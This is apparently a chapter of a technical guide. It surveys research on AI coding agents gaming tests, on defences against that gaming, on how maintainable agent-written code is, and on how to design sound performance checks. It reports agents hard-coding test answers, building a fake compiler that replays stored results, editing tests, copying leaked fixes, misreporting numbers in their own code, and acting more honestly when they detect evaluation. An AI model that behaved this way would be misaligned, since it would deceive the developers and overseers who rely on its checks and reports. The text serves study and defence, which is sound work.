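The wrong fixes in the previous section mostly passed by accident, because nobody had thought of a test that would reject them. But an agent can also aim at the check directly. Developers often tell an unattended agent to continue until every check passes, and fixing the bug is only one way to do that. The agent could also write code that works only for the tested inputs, weaken the tests, or copy a solution from somewhere else. Researchers call it reward hacking, or gaming the check, when an agent passes without doing the task.

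Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. An agent that keeps trying until it passes a test may find a weakness in the test before it finds the solution, so a larger share of its wrong work gets through.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this with tasks that no honest solution could pass. They changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, told agents to follow the descriptions and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as a violation. When agents built on 2025 models could see which tests had failed and resubmit, their average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks, but it also rose from 33% to 38% on one set of impossible tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, point out that some of these violations consisted of correcting a wrong test,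 which a developer might well want, even though the instructions ruled it out.

### Honest mistakes and gaming

Suppose the only test for the invoicing bug is the date from the report, 31/12/2025. The wrong fix from earlier, which reads the month first and tries the day first after an error, is an honest attempt to read dates and gets most of them right. A gamed fix would return the expected answer for 31/12/2025 and leave the function otherwise unchanged. Both fixes would pass the visible test and fail a held-out test of 03/04/2025, so a developer couldn't tell from the test results alone whether the agent had made a mistake or gamed the test.

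*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of gaming and ordinary bugs in code written by small language models. One function, which the researchers count as gaming, was supposed to add up squares but just contained the answers to the two visible tests and returned zero for everything else. Another, which they count as an ordinary bug, calculated how long a series of effects lasted and went wrong when two of them overlapped, which never happened in the visible tests.

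Gabor and colleagues found programs that solved a problem properly for small inputs but returned the most likely answer for large ones. They call these heuristic solutions and consider them undesirable, but not blatant gaming. In their tests, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4 submitted heuristic solutions for 21% of 145 programming-contest problems and hard-coded the answers to test cases for 2%.

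A wrong program that passes the checks is a false pass whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the agent missed a case by mistake, the developer can add a test for it and the agent will probably fix the program. An agent that memorises answers can memorise the new one too, so the developer has to keep some tests out of its reach or read the code.

### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

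Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible and held-out tests on much larger programs. In each of their 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete program from a written description and some starter code. The smallest task is a reader for the data format JSON, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The held-out tests combine those features, as a user would. The researchers then calculate

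gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require it to do all three in one query, such as joining a table of employees to a table of departments, grouping the result by department and keeping only some of the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one counts for about nine percentage points.

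In the most blatant case of gaming, OpenAI's agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line program that compiled nothing. The program recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, but the software managing the run kept the fake one because it had the best score on the visible tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
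|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Fake C compiler with stored results | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Carlini's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, whichever model it used, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

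The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But size is a rough guide, since it explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

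Thinner testing may explain part of this trend. The short tasks had 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs were about nine times the size. The short tasks therefore had one test for roughly every 100 lines, and the long ones had one for every 840. Bun's successful port was far larger than anything in this benchmark, but its agents worked against more than 60,000 tests. The results therefore show that a few dozen single-feature tests are not enough for large tasks, not that large tasks are unsuitable for unattended agents.

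Models that did better on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. All the models had almost the same visible scores, so the smaller gaps mostly mean that the stronger models wrote programs that worked better.

The typical gap stayed above zero even when the agents worked for longer, and in several setups the worst gaps grew in the later steps. With more attempts, the agents could improve their programs, but they could also add fixes for individual tests without making the parts work together.

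The researchers also tried adding visible tests that combined features. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know what is missing, but not when combining the features is too hard for it.

### How much of the gap is gaming?

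Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. They argue that the task description already requires the features to work together, so a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests. But an honest attempt that failed would also leave a gap. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure was the one in the SQL example, which they say was not deliberate.

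Nicholas Carlini's compiler, described earlier, is a good test of their definition. The agents that wrote it had never worked against this benchmark's visible tests, so they can't have been gaming them, yet the compiler has a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The suite the agents had worked against contained only valid programs. That suite supplied 150 of the 299 held-out tests, so a completely new set might have produced a larger gap.

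Ranking programs by the gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has no gap. The real compiler that Codex abandoned has a smaller gap than Carlini's, though it passes about half as many held-out tests.

The benchmark is therefore much better evidence of how much a visible score can overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat. A developer who plans to merge code without reading it has reason to worry about the overstatement, whatever its cause.

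### Gaming during training

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reports an automatic review of how one of its models behaved on training tasks made from GitHub pull requests. The model passed 60% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
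| Altering the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Altering the tests was not associated with success. The team had already closed some known loopholes, for example by removing later changes from each project's history, and it thinks this made many shortcuts less rewarding. The model may also have resorted to tampering when it was already failing, in which case the low pass rate would partly reflect harder tasks. The table doesn't provide enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

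The categories are also broad. In one of the team's examples of altering tests, an agent added a new file to the test folder to reproduce a bug. This is normal practice in most projects, though this agent had noted an instruction not to touch the tests. The 3.7% and 30% therefore probably include some behaviour that most developers would accept.

Copying an existing solution was the shortcut most closely linked to success. This is a serious problem in training, because the model is rewarded for finding answers instead of working them out. In everyday work, though, a developer might be glad to hear that someone had already published a fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, also describes leaked solutions as a recurring problem in training on code repairs. That model's developers cut off network access to published fixes and audited its behaviour throughout training.

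Besides using its AI judge to filter out faulty training tasks, the Qwen team added a monitor that examined everything the model did during an attempt. If the monitor detected a suspicious pattern, such as the model opening the original pull request, the model lost part of its reward. The team regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the list of patterns the monitor checked for.

With the monitor added to training, the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average across three versions of SWE-bench, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The paper's introduction credits both the filter and the monitor, but this comparison doesn't measure what the filter contributed.

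The total pass rate, counting both proper solutions and shortcuts, fell from about 69% to 61% when the model was trained with the monitor. Anyone looking only at passes would therefore have chosen the model trained without it, although that model solved far fewer tasks properly. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the same monitor both penalised shortcuts and counted them. A model could have learned to avoid the shortcuts the monitor detects while still taking others that it misses.

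Models can also learn to game tests from their training examples. Khalifa and colleagues gave small models an arithmetic puzzle along with the file that tested the answer, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, two learned to game the test. The researchers repeated the experiment with the other six, but first trained them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which around 1.2% were gamed. After reinforcement learning, one of the six gamed the test more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the gamed examples, its rate of gaming stayed near zero and it solved more puzzles than with any other remedy they tried. These models are far smaller than those behind current coding agents, but the experiment shows that a small share of gamed examples can be enough to lead a model to game its test.

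### Newer models and real projects

Agents released in late 2026 still take shortcuts, though some do so less often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 took a shortcut in about 30% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%, with almost all of Fable 5.2's shortcuts on two tasks. In some of those runs, Fable 5.2 also gave a false account of the numbers in its own code.

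On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, a company that tests an agent's honesty before using it may see more honest behaviour in the test than in daily work.

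Code accepted by real projects shows little sign of widespread test tampering. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java projects from January 2025 to April 2026. Compared with human changes of similar size in the same project, agent-assisted changes had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting them, and were more likely to add new ones. The study leaves out rejected pull requests, which may include the worst cases, and a person worked alongside the agent on many of the changes. Still, if agents routinely deleted inconvenient tests and maintainers failed to notice, the odds of deletion would probably be higher.

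### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from changing the tests used to judge its work. A team can make them read-only, or restore the original versions before the final run. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. The defence did not stop models from writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

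The test environment needs protection too, since an agent might alter a setting or a supporting library instead of the tests. *BenchShield* (2026) examined several ways to separate an agent from the system that grades its work. Running the final check in a separate environment closed most of the known loopholes in four of seven categories, with little overhead. Hiding the test files and making the task files read-only closed fewer.

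Held-out tests deal with memorised answers, because an agent can't prepare for inputs it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, the agents almost never passed an impossible task, but they also solved fewer ordinary ones because they couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. A sensible compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and keep a few back. The SQL example suggests that the held-back tests should combine several features. They also have to stay hidden, because if the developer reports each failure and asks the agent to try again, the agent can start working towards those tests too.

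A person should also review any change to existing tests. Banning such changes would be too strict, because some correct fixes require them. If an old test for the invoicing program expected 03/04/2025 to mean 4 March, the agent would have to change that test to repair the function properly. A script can flag these changes, so the reviewer has to read only a few lines and decide whether the new expected result is right.

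Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help if they thought a task contained an error. This reduced GPT-5's violations from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On short exercises, GPT-5 broke the rules in 92% of cases when told to follow the description and pass all the tests, but in only 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. Stricter wording made less difference on larger tasks.

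Unfair tests also seem to encourage gaming. In nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors. The three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, wrote in expected answers for four, three and two of those nine problems. On the 145 problems with fair tests, they did so for one, three and none. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a test that keeps rejecting an agent's correct solution can apparently end up passing a gamed one, because the agent has little else left to try.

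Asking an agent to look for gaming in its own work is less dependable. The SpecBench paper includes an earlier study of this approach with agents that were optimising code. Self-review after each apparent improvement reduced the share of misleading improvements from 78.5% to 59.1% when the task was to speed up code for graphics processors. But the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when the task was to find better methods for problems such as scheduling and packing.

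### Which detection methods worked

Gabor and colleagues let agents read and edit both their solutions and the test files, and compared three ways to detect gaming afterwards. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

An AI judge that read the problem and the finished code worked best for detecting gaming. On the problems with fair tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. On the nine problems with unfair tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases, though most of these errors were debatable. The 308 solutions in this comparison contained only 12 cases of gaming, and nobody checked every solution that raised no suspicion.

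Held-out tests added little to the detection of gaming and produced errors in both directions. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Reviewers classed seven of these as gaming, three as heuristic solutions and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests without solving the problem in general. A developer who only wants to keep out wrong code would want the honest mistakes rejected too, so this result counts against held-out tests more as a detector of gaming than as a defence against wrong code.

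Alerts for edited test files mostly caught harmless behaviour. Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself.

AI judges may do worse on ordinary software than on short contest problems, which are precisely described and can be solved in one file. Zhong and colleagues found that AI judges caught 86% to 89% of violations on the contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files of an existing project.

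## Does code that passes its tests cost more later?

Code can pass every test without gaming any of them and still be hard to change. Suppose the agent at the invoicing company fixes the date bug properly, but writes separate day-first code for the import screen, the payment reminders and the tax report. All the dates are right, so the tests pass. A year later the company opens an office in the United States and needs month-first dates there. Whoever makes that change has to find all three places, and if they miss the reminders, American customers will get them on the wrong day.

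Tests run at merge time can't measure how much extra work the code will cause later, because they check what the program does now and the extra work depends on what someone will want it to do in the future. A reviewer can sometimes predict this, and METR's maintainers rejected some passing changes for poor code quality. If nobody reviews the changes, an unattended agent keeps building on the awkward code.

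### Many changes in a row

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with a long series of changes. Their benchmark has 98 tasks from the history of seven open-source projects, and many of the tasks depend on earlier ones. The score combines how much of the required behaviour an agent adds with how little it breaks. Leading models scored over 80% when each task started from the developers' code. When the agents had to build on their own earlier changes, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they broke things faster than they repaired them.

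Tests detected those faults, so a team that ran the same tests and refused to merge failing code would probably have avoided many of them. To find out whether agent code takes more work later even when nothing has visibly broken, researchers need to compare two versions that have passed the same tests.

### Writing the same functions twice

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made that comparison with a method called CodeThread. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

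1. The researchers take the project as it stood before the original fix and empty the functions that the task involves, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent writes the functions again from a description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the tests that the human version passed and still fails the tests for the fix, so that it hasn't already solved the next step.
3. The same model then tackles the original issue twice, starting once from the human functions and once from the agent's.
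4. The benchmark's tests judge both results.

The researchers used four benchmarks and four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the tasks common to all four models, success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Type of later task | Tasks | Average change on agent code (points) | Range across models |
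|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring (restructuring code) | 70 | −8.2 | −15.7 to +2.9 |
| Features and refactoring together | 22 | −6.8 | −18.2 to 0 |
| Features | 104 | −6.3 | −15.4 to −2.9 |
| Bug fixes | 210 | −4.1 | −7.6 to +0.5 |

The model did better on agent code in three of the other four combinations, and the fourth was a tie. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude gained 6.2 on FeatBench, a benchmark of new features. Each gain comes from one or two tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench also comes from two tasks, since the benchmark had only 16 shared tasks. The order of the task types in the table is also uncertain because there were so few refactoring tasks.

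The overall result, which includes tasks the models didn't share, is firmer. In 454 cases, a model solved the issue from only one of the two versions. It succeeded on the human code in 292 of them and on the agent code in 162, a gap of about 5 points across all attempts. Each model had one attempt per version, so luck must have decided some of these cases, but luck alone would have produced a more even split.

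Memorization may also have contributed. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a memorized fix would fit the human-written functions better than the agent-written ones.

### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues looked for patterns in 405 of these cases. They measured cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which penalises nested code), the number of executable statements, and Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the symbols in the code. None of these measurements of the rewritten functions helped predict which version would lead to a solution.

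Input validation and error handling were better predictors. When the agent's functions handled bad input or errors differently from the human ones, the odds that the model succeeded only on the human code were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human version of the invoicing function might stop with an error when it can't read a date, while the agent's version returns an empty value. If the existing tests contain only readable dates, both versions pass. The next task might be to show a message whenever a date is unreadable. An agent could write code that shows the message only when the function stops with an error, so the message would never appear with the agent's version of the function.

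In a case like this, the two versions already behaved differently before the next task began, in a way the tests missed. Stricter tests at the first merge could have prevented later failures of this kind, but they may be a small share of the total. An AI judge connected the failed test to a difference in the first version's behaviour in only 54 of 262 cases, and most of the other failures remain unexplained.

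### When all the earlier tests pass

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 100 sequences of three small changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change both from the developers' code and from their own earlier work, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Starting from their own work lowered their success on the new task by 5.6 points.

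In two thirds of the pairs, however, the agent's earlier work was already failing hidden tests for an earlier task, sometimes because the agent had produced no valid change at all. When that work passed all the earlier tests, the gap on the new task was only 1.4 points (95% confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better). Pan and colleagues conclude that the overall gap comes mainly from inherited failures, and that agent code that keeps earlier tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

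The two experiments' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, because that interval almost reaches CodeThread's average drop for bug fixes. Pan and colleagues' tests also covered the specific behaviour the agent had just been asked to add, while CodeThread relied on existing tests, which may have missed more differences.

One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows that code can pass its tests and still have a problem. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The library's developer had defined some missing names once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task's tests used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. When the agent later had to extend how the library handles weekdays, other code needed the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed. That code came from the project's real history, so its programmers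 had written it for the developer's version. Programmers working with the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names much sooner.

### Ninety days after the merge

Records from real projects give a more reassuring picture. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, including 4,027 by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The study measured maintenance by counting later commits (saved changes) to the file that each pull request had changed most:

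churn = 100 × later commits to that file / lines changed in the pull request

None of the five agents had higher churn than people. Codex and Devin were at about the human level, and Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were below it. Revert rates, which show how often developers undid a change, varied more:

| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
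| People | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Codex's rate was about half the human rate and Devin's about 1.3 times it. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people.

Dividing by the number of lines favours large pull requests. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52. A single later commit gives the Claude Code pull request a churn of 0.2 and the human one 1.9, although the work may be the same. Without the division, Claude Code's figure was only slightly below the human one. The revert rates are rough too, because Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of commit messages and would have missed cases where a developer rewrote the code without calling it a revert.

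Differences between projects can also distort the comparison. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the churn analysis on 215 AIDev projects. When they controlled for project, no agent differed significantly from people. They also ran 88 analyses of how soon developers changed each line. Code from the four agents that people supervise more closely, most of it Copilot's, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method. Comparisons within the same projects found no difference, but they could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more, so they don't rule out a substantial one.

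### Changes and repairs are different things

A developer may change a line of code because it is wrong or because the product has grown, and only the first reason is a sign of poor work. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) separated these two kinds of change in 182 projects over about a year. Agent and human code needed maintenance at similar rates overall, but agent code had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance, which is mostly bug fixes. A project's rate of corrective maintenance also tended to rise in the months after its share of agent code rose.

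The maintenance burden of agent code was higher in projects that merged a larger share of changes without review, by about 6% for every additional 10 percentage points. Projects with weaker tests also tended to have a higher burden, but that link was not statistically significant. These are correlations, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

The higher rate of repairs is also uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their own data, agent code needed more repairs if language models sorted the changes by purpose and fewer if simple keyword rules took priority, but neither difference was significant. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett also found more later fixes to agents' work, using an AI judge to confirm that each fix addressed the earlier change. The fixes were rare, following 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of people's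 within 30 days. The same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' work, so part of the extra burden is the cost of running the agent and the work of reviewing its repairs.

### How both results can be true

CodeThread's drop in success is compatible with Kraishan's normal levels of maintenance because the two studies covered different code. CodeThread included every agent version that met its test conditions, with no human review. In real projects, developers choose which tasks to give an agent and maintainers reject some of the results, so the worst code may never enter the 90-day record.

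The studies also measure different things. CodeThread records whether a model can solve one issue in one attempt. Kraishan counts commits, and a developer who needs an afternoon to understand a confusing function may still make only one commit. Ninety days is also a small part of a program's life. The invoicing company's three copies of the date code would do no harm until the American office opened, and by then the study would have ended.

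The models also differed. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the models in CodeThread were released, and all of these systems are now old. Better models may write code that is easier to extend, and they may also be better at working with code that is hard to extend.

Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made 87.7% of the later changes to agent code, but agents did the later work in both CodeThread and Pan and colleagues' experiment, so neither measured the effect on human developers. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended that code without AI. The second group took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it. But the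 experiment took place in late 2024, when a person still guided the assistant throughout, so it provides little evidence about code from unattended agents.

### Using the next change as a check

A team could check maintainability automatically by copying these experiments. It would choose a plausible future task with good tests, have an agent attempt it on the code before and after a proposed change, and reject the change if the agent's success rate fell too far.

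This would usually take too many attempts to be practical for a single merge. Suppose the agent solves the trial task 50% of the time on the old code and 45% on the new code, a gap like CodeThread's. The team would need about 1,600 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 60% to 30%, about 40 attempts on each version would be enough. The result also depends on guessing the right future task. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier change was more likely to help with the next task if it had touched the functions that task needed, and nobody can know in advance which functions those will be.

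The method is more practical for choosing between agents. A team can take pairs of related changes from its own history, let each agent redo the first, and then see how often the second succeeds. The team can spread the attempts over many tasks and doesn't have to repeat the trial for every merge.

For everyday merges, teams can use checks that take less work. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the tests from every earlier task and running them all after each change. They also suggest that teams needn't review agent code for style or structure if it passes its tests, but this goes further than their evidence, which covers only three small changes in a row and no human programmers working on the code later. A limit on code complexity is easy to automate, but neither experiment showed that complexity predicted when agent code would make the next task fail.

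CodeThread's results suggest adding another check when an agent rewrites existing code, by running the old and new versions on bad input as well as good. For the invoicing program, a script could give both versions an empty field and the date 31/02/2025, and flag any difference in their responses for a person to review.

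## Can performance work be turned into a pass-or-fail task?

Speed seems easier to check than maintainability, because reviewers can time a program when a pull request arrives but can't measure how hard it will make next year's changes. Someone must first turn "this seems slow" into a target time. Even then, the measured time depends on the machine, the data and chance as well as the code, and a faster program may use more memory or give wrong answers.

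### Why one timing isn't enough

A program's running time varies from run to run, partly for reasons unrelated to the code change being tested. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the order in which the build joined a program's parts could make a speed-up look like a slowdown. In another experiment, on rented cloud computers, researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only if they ran both versions of the program on the same machine in random order.

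Results vary between machines too. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks from 2025, ask agents to speed up real projects and compare the results with optimisations by human developers. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the human speedups on several machines. The optimised code was faster than the original in every run on 470 of 498 SWE-fficiency tasks and 91 of 102 GSO tasks, but on only 48 of 140 SWE-Perf tasks. For SWE-Perf, the median change in running time was 0.03%, while the change measured for a given task typically varied by 1.4 percentage points between runs. SWE-Perf times a project's tests, which may spend little time running the improved code, so some of those optimisations may well have helped users without showing up in the timings.

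The amount of data can also decide whether a change is an improvement. Qi and colleagues found that a new search method in the library java-util was 9% slower than the old one with four keys and 4.8 times faster with 600. Whether to merge it depends on how many keys people normally have, which no one can learn from the code. In another project, Copilot cut the time to load a module from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing part of the work. The maintainer rejected the change because every session would need that work a moment later.

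Making a program faster may also have drawbacks that timing it doesn't measure. Caching, a common way to speed up a program, stores results so that the program doesn't have to calculate them again. The stored results take up memory, and on a busy server that can matter more than the time saved.

### Designing a sound check

Suppose the invoicing program takes 40 seconds to prepare a month's statements, and the company wants it to be at least 1.25 times as fast, which means 32 seconds or less. A sound check would work like this:

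1. Build the old and new versions with the same settings and run both on the same machine, with a copy of a real month's data.
2. Run each version a dozen times in random order, so that a busy spell on the machine is likely to affect both.
3. Divide the old version's median time by the new version's to get the speed-up, and calculate a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precise that figure is.
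4. Pass the change only if the whole interval lies above 1.25.
5. Fail it if the statements differ, an existing test fails or memory use exceeds an agreed limit.

If the new version takes 30 seconds, the speed-up is 1.33. The change passes if the interval around that figure is 1.28 to 1.39. If the interval is 1.10 to 1.61, the result is inconclusive, and the script should do more runs instead of returning a pass. The 24 runs take about 14 minutes, which is slow for CI, but the machine time costs little compared with a developer's time.

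Fixing the threshold beforehand stops people from settling for whatever speed-up the agent happens to reach. Repeated attempts are a separate problem, because an agent that keeps measuring will eventually pass by chance. If a check requires only that the interval lie above 1, a change that makes no difference passes about 2.5% of the time. An agent that tries 20 such changes has about a 40% chance of at least one pass. The remedy is to measure the agent's final version again with fresh runs.

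A check can count some kinds of resource use instead of timing the code, which removes most of the noise. Among the agents' changes that Qi and colleagues tested, one reduced memory allocations from 218 to 27 per operation, and this count barely depends on the machine. But a lower count doesn't guarantee a shorter wait, so a team still needs to measure time if users complained about waiting.

Step 5 is easier for performance work than for most other tasks. The program should behave as it did before, so the old version can supply the expected answers, as it did in the large rewrites described earlier.

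### From six seconds to 70 milliseconds

Cal.com makes scheduling software, and its `getSlots` function lists the times when someone can book an appointment. Qi and colleagues describe how Devin worked on the function after it had started taking about 6 seconds with hundreds of date ranges. The old code searched a whole list repeatedly. Devin replaced this with a sorted list and a search that stops at the first match, and reported that the time had dropped to about 70 milliseconds.

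Devin also added a test to CI that builds up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if the function takes two seconds or more. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, and another approved the pull request. The first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement.

If Devin's figures hold for the test data, the two limits would have these effects on later versions:

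| Time on the test data | Compared with 70 ms | Two-second limit | One-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 milliseconds | the same | pass | pass |
| 700 milliseconds | 10 times as long | pass | pass |
| 1.5 seconds | 21 times as long | pass | fail |
| 6 seconds | 86 times as long | fail | fail |

The test would catch a return to the old code, which is presumably why Devin added it. But a later change could make the function 28 times slower and still pass. Other tests have to check whether the answers are correct, since a function that returned an empty list would finish well within the two-second limit. An agent tried to speed up time zone handling in a separate change, which Cal.com rejected. When Qi and colleagues ran the new code, it was 25% slower than the original and returned only half the available slots for one time zone.

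A generous limit makes sense because CI machines differ in speed, and a limit of 100 milliseconds would cause false failures whenever one was busy. Comparing each change with the previous version on the same machine avoids this problem, but it can miss a gradual decline. If the check tolerates slowdowns of up to 5%, ten changes that each make the function 4% slower will all pass, and the function will end up 48% slower. A team can catch the decline by also comparing each change with a fixed older release.

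In *Finding and fixing O(n²) performance bottlenecks*, Williams, Cal.com's head of engineering, recommends a stronger set of checks that time a function on increasing amounts of data, compare times on every pull request and block merges that make the program slower. It is useful to test how quickly the running time grows with the data, because that depends less on the machine than the running time itself does. When the data doubles, code like the old `getSlots` takes about four times as long, while code that does a fixed amount of work per item takes about twice as long. A test could therefore require that 2,000 date ranges take less than three times as long as 1,000.

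A limit can also be so generous that the old code passes the test. In the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allowed a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. Qi and colleagues found that the original code needed about 41 microseconds, less than a two-thousandth of the limit, so the test passed with or without Copilot's change. Like a reproduction test, a performance test should fail on the old code.

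### Agents' speed-ups in real projects

Agents rarely include even a loose test with their performance fixes. Qi and colleagues searched a version of AIDev that runs to October 2025 and found 1,262 pull requests in which an agent tried to fix a performance problem. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark, and about a third of those used an unrealistically small amount of data.

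The researchers then measured 30 of the merged fixes by running the old and new versions 12 times each, in alternating order, on three sizes of data. A fix counted as delivering its improvement if it ran at least 5% faster or used at least 5% fewer resources on the largest size, the difference was statistically significant, and the confidence interval reached the improvement claimed in the pull request, if it gave a figure.

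| Result | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than the pull request claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain of 5% or more | 6 |
| Slower or more costly | 3 |

The fixes' own tests did little to distinguish these groups. The tests also ran on the old code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17 of those.

Some of the fixes also had correctness problems. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines and compared the two versions' outputs. In 14 of the 30 fixes, behaviour changed in a way the pull request didn't mention. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function should handle. The java-util search, for example, could miss a key if a program had added its keys in descending order, and the project later repaired it. Timing the code would not reveal such faults, and the existing tests had not detected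 them.

The researchers chose these 30 fixes because each changed a test and could be built and measured reliably, which favoured small fixes whose gains easily disappear. They warn that 9 failures out of 30 may overstate the usual rate. The agents tested are also more than a year old.

Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected fixes whose pull requests had reported a measurement. The claimed improvement held up in six cases, partly in four and not at all in 13. In one of the failures, the "before" and "after" measurements in the pull request came from the same version of the code. This part of the study used only three runs per version and mostly workloads that an AI agent had made up, so it can't show whether maintainers are good at rejecting fixes that don't work.

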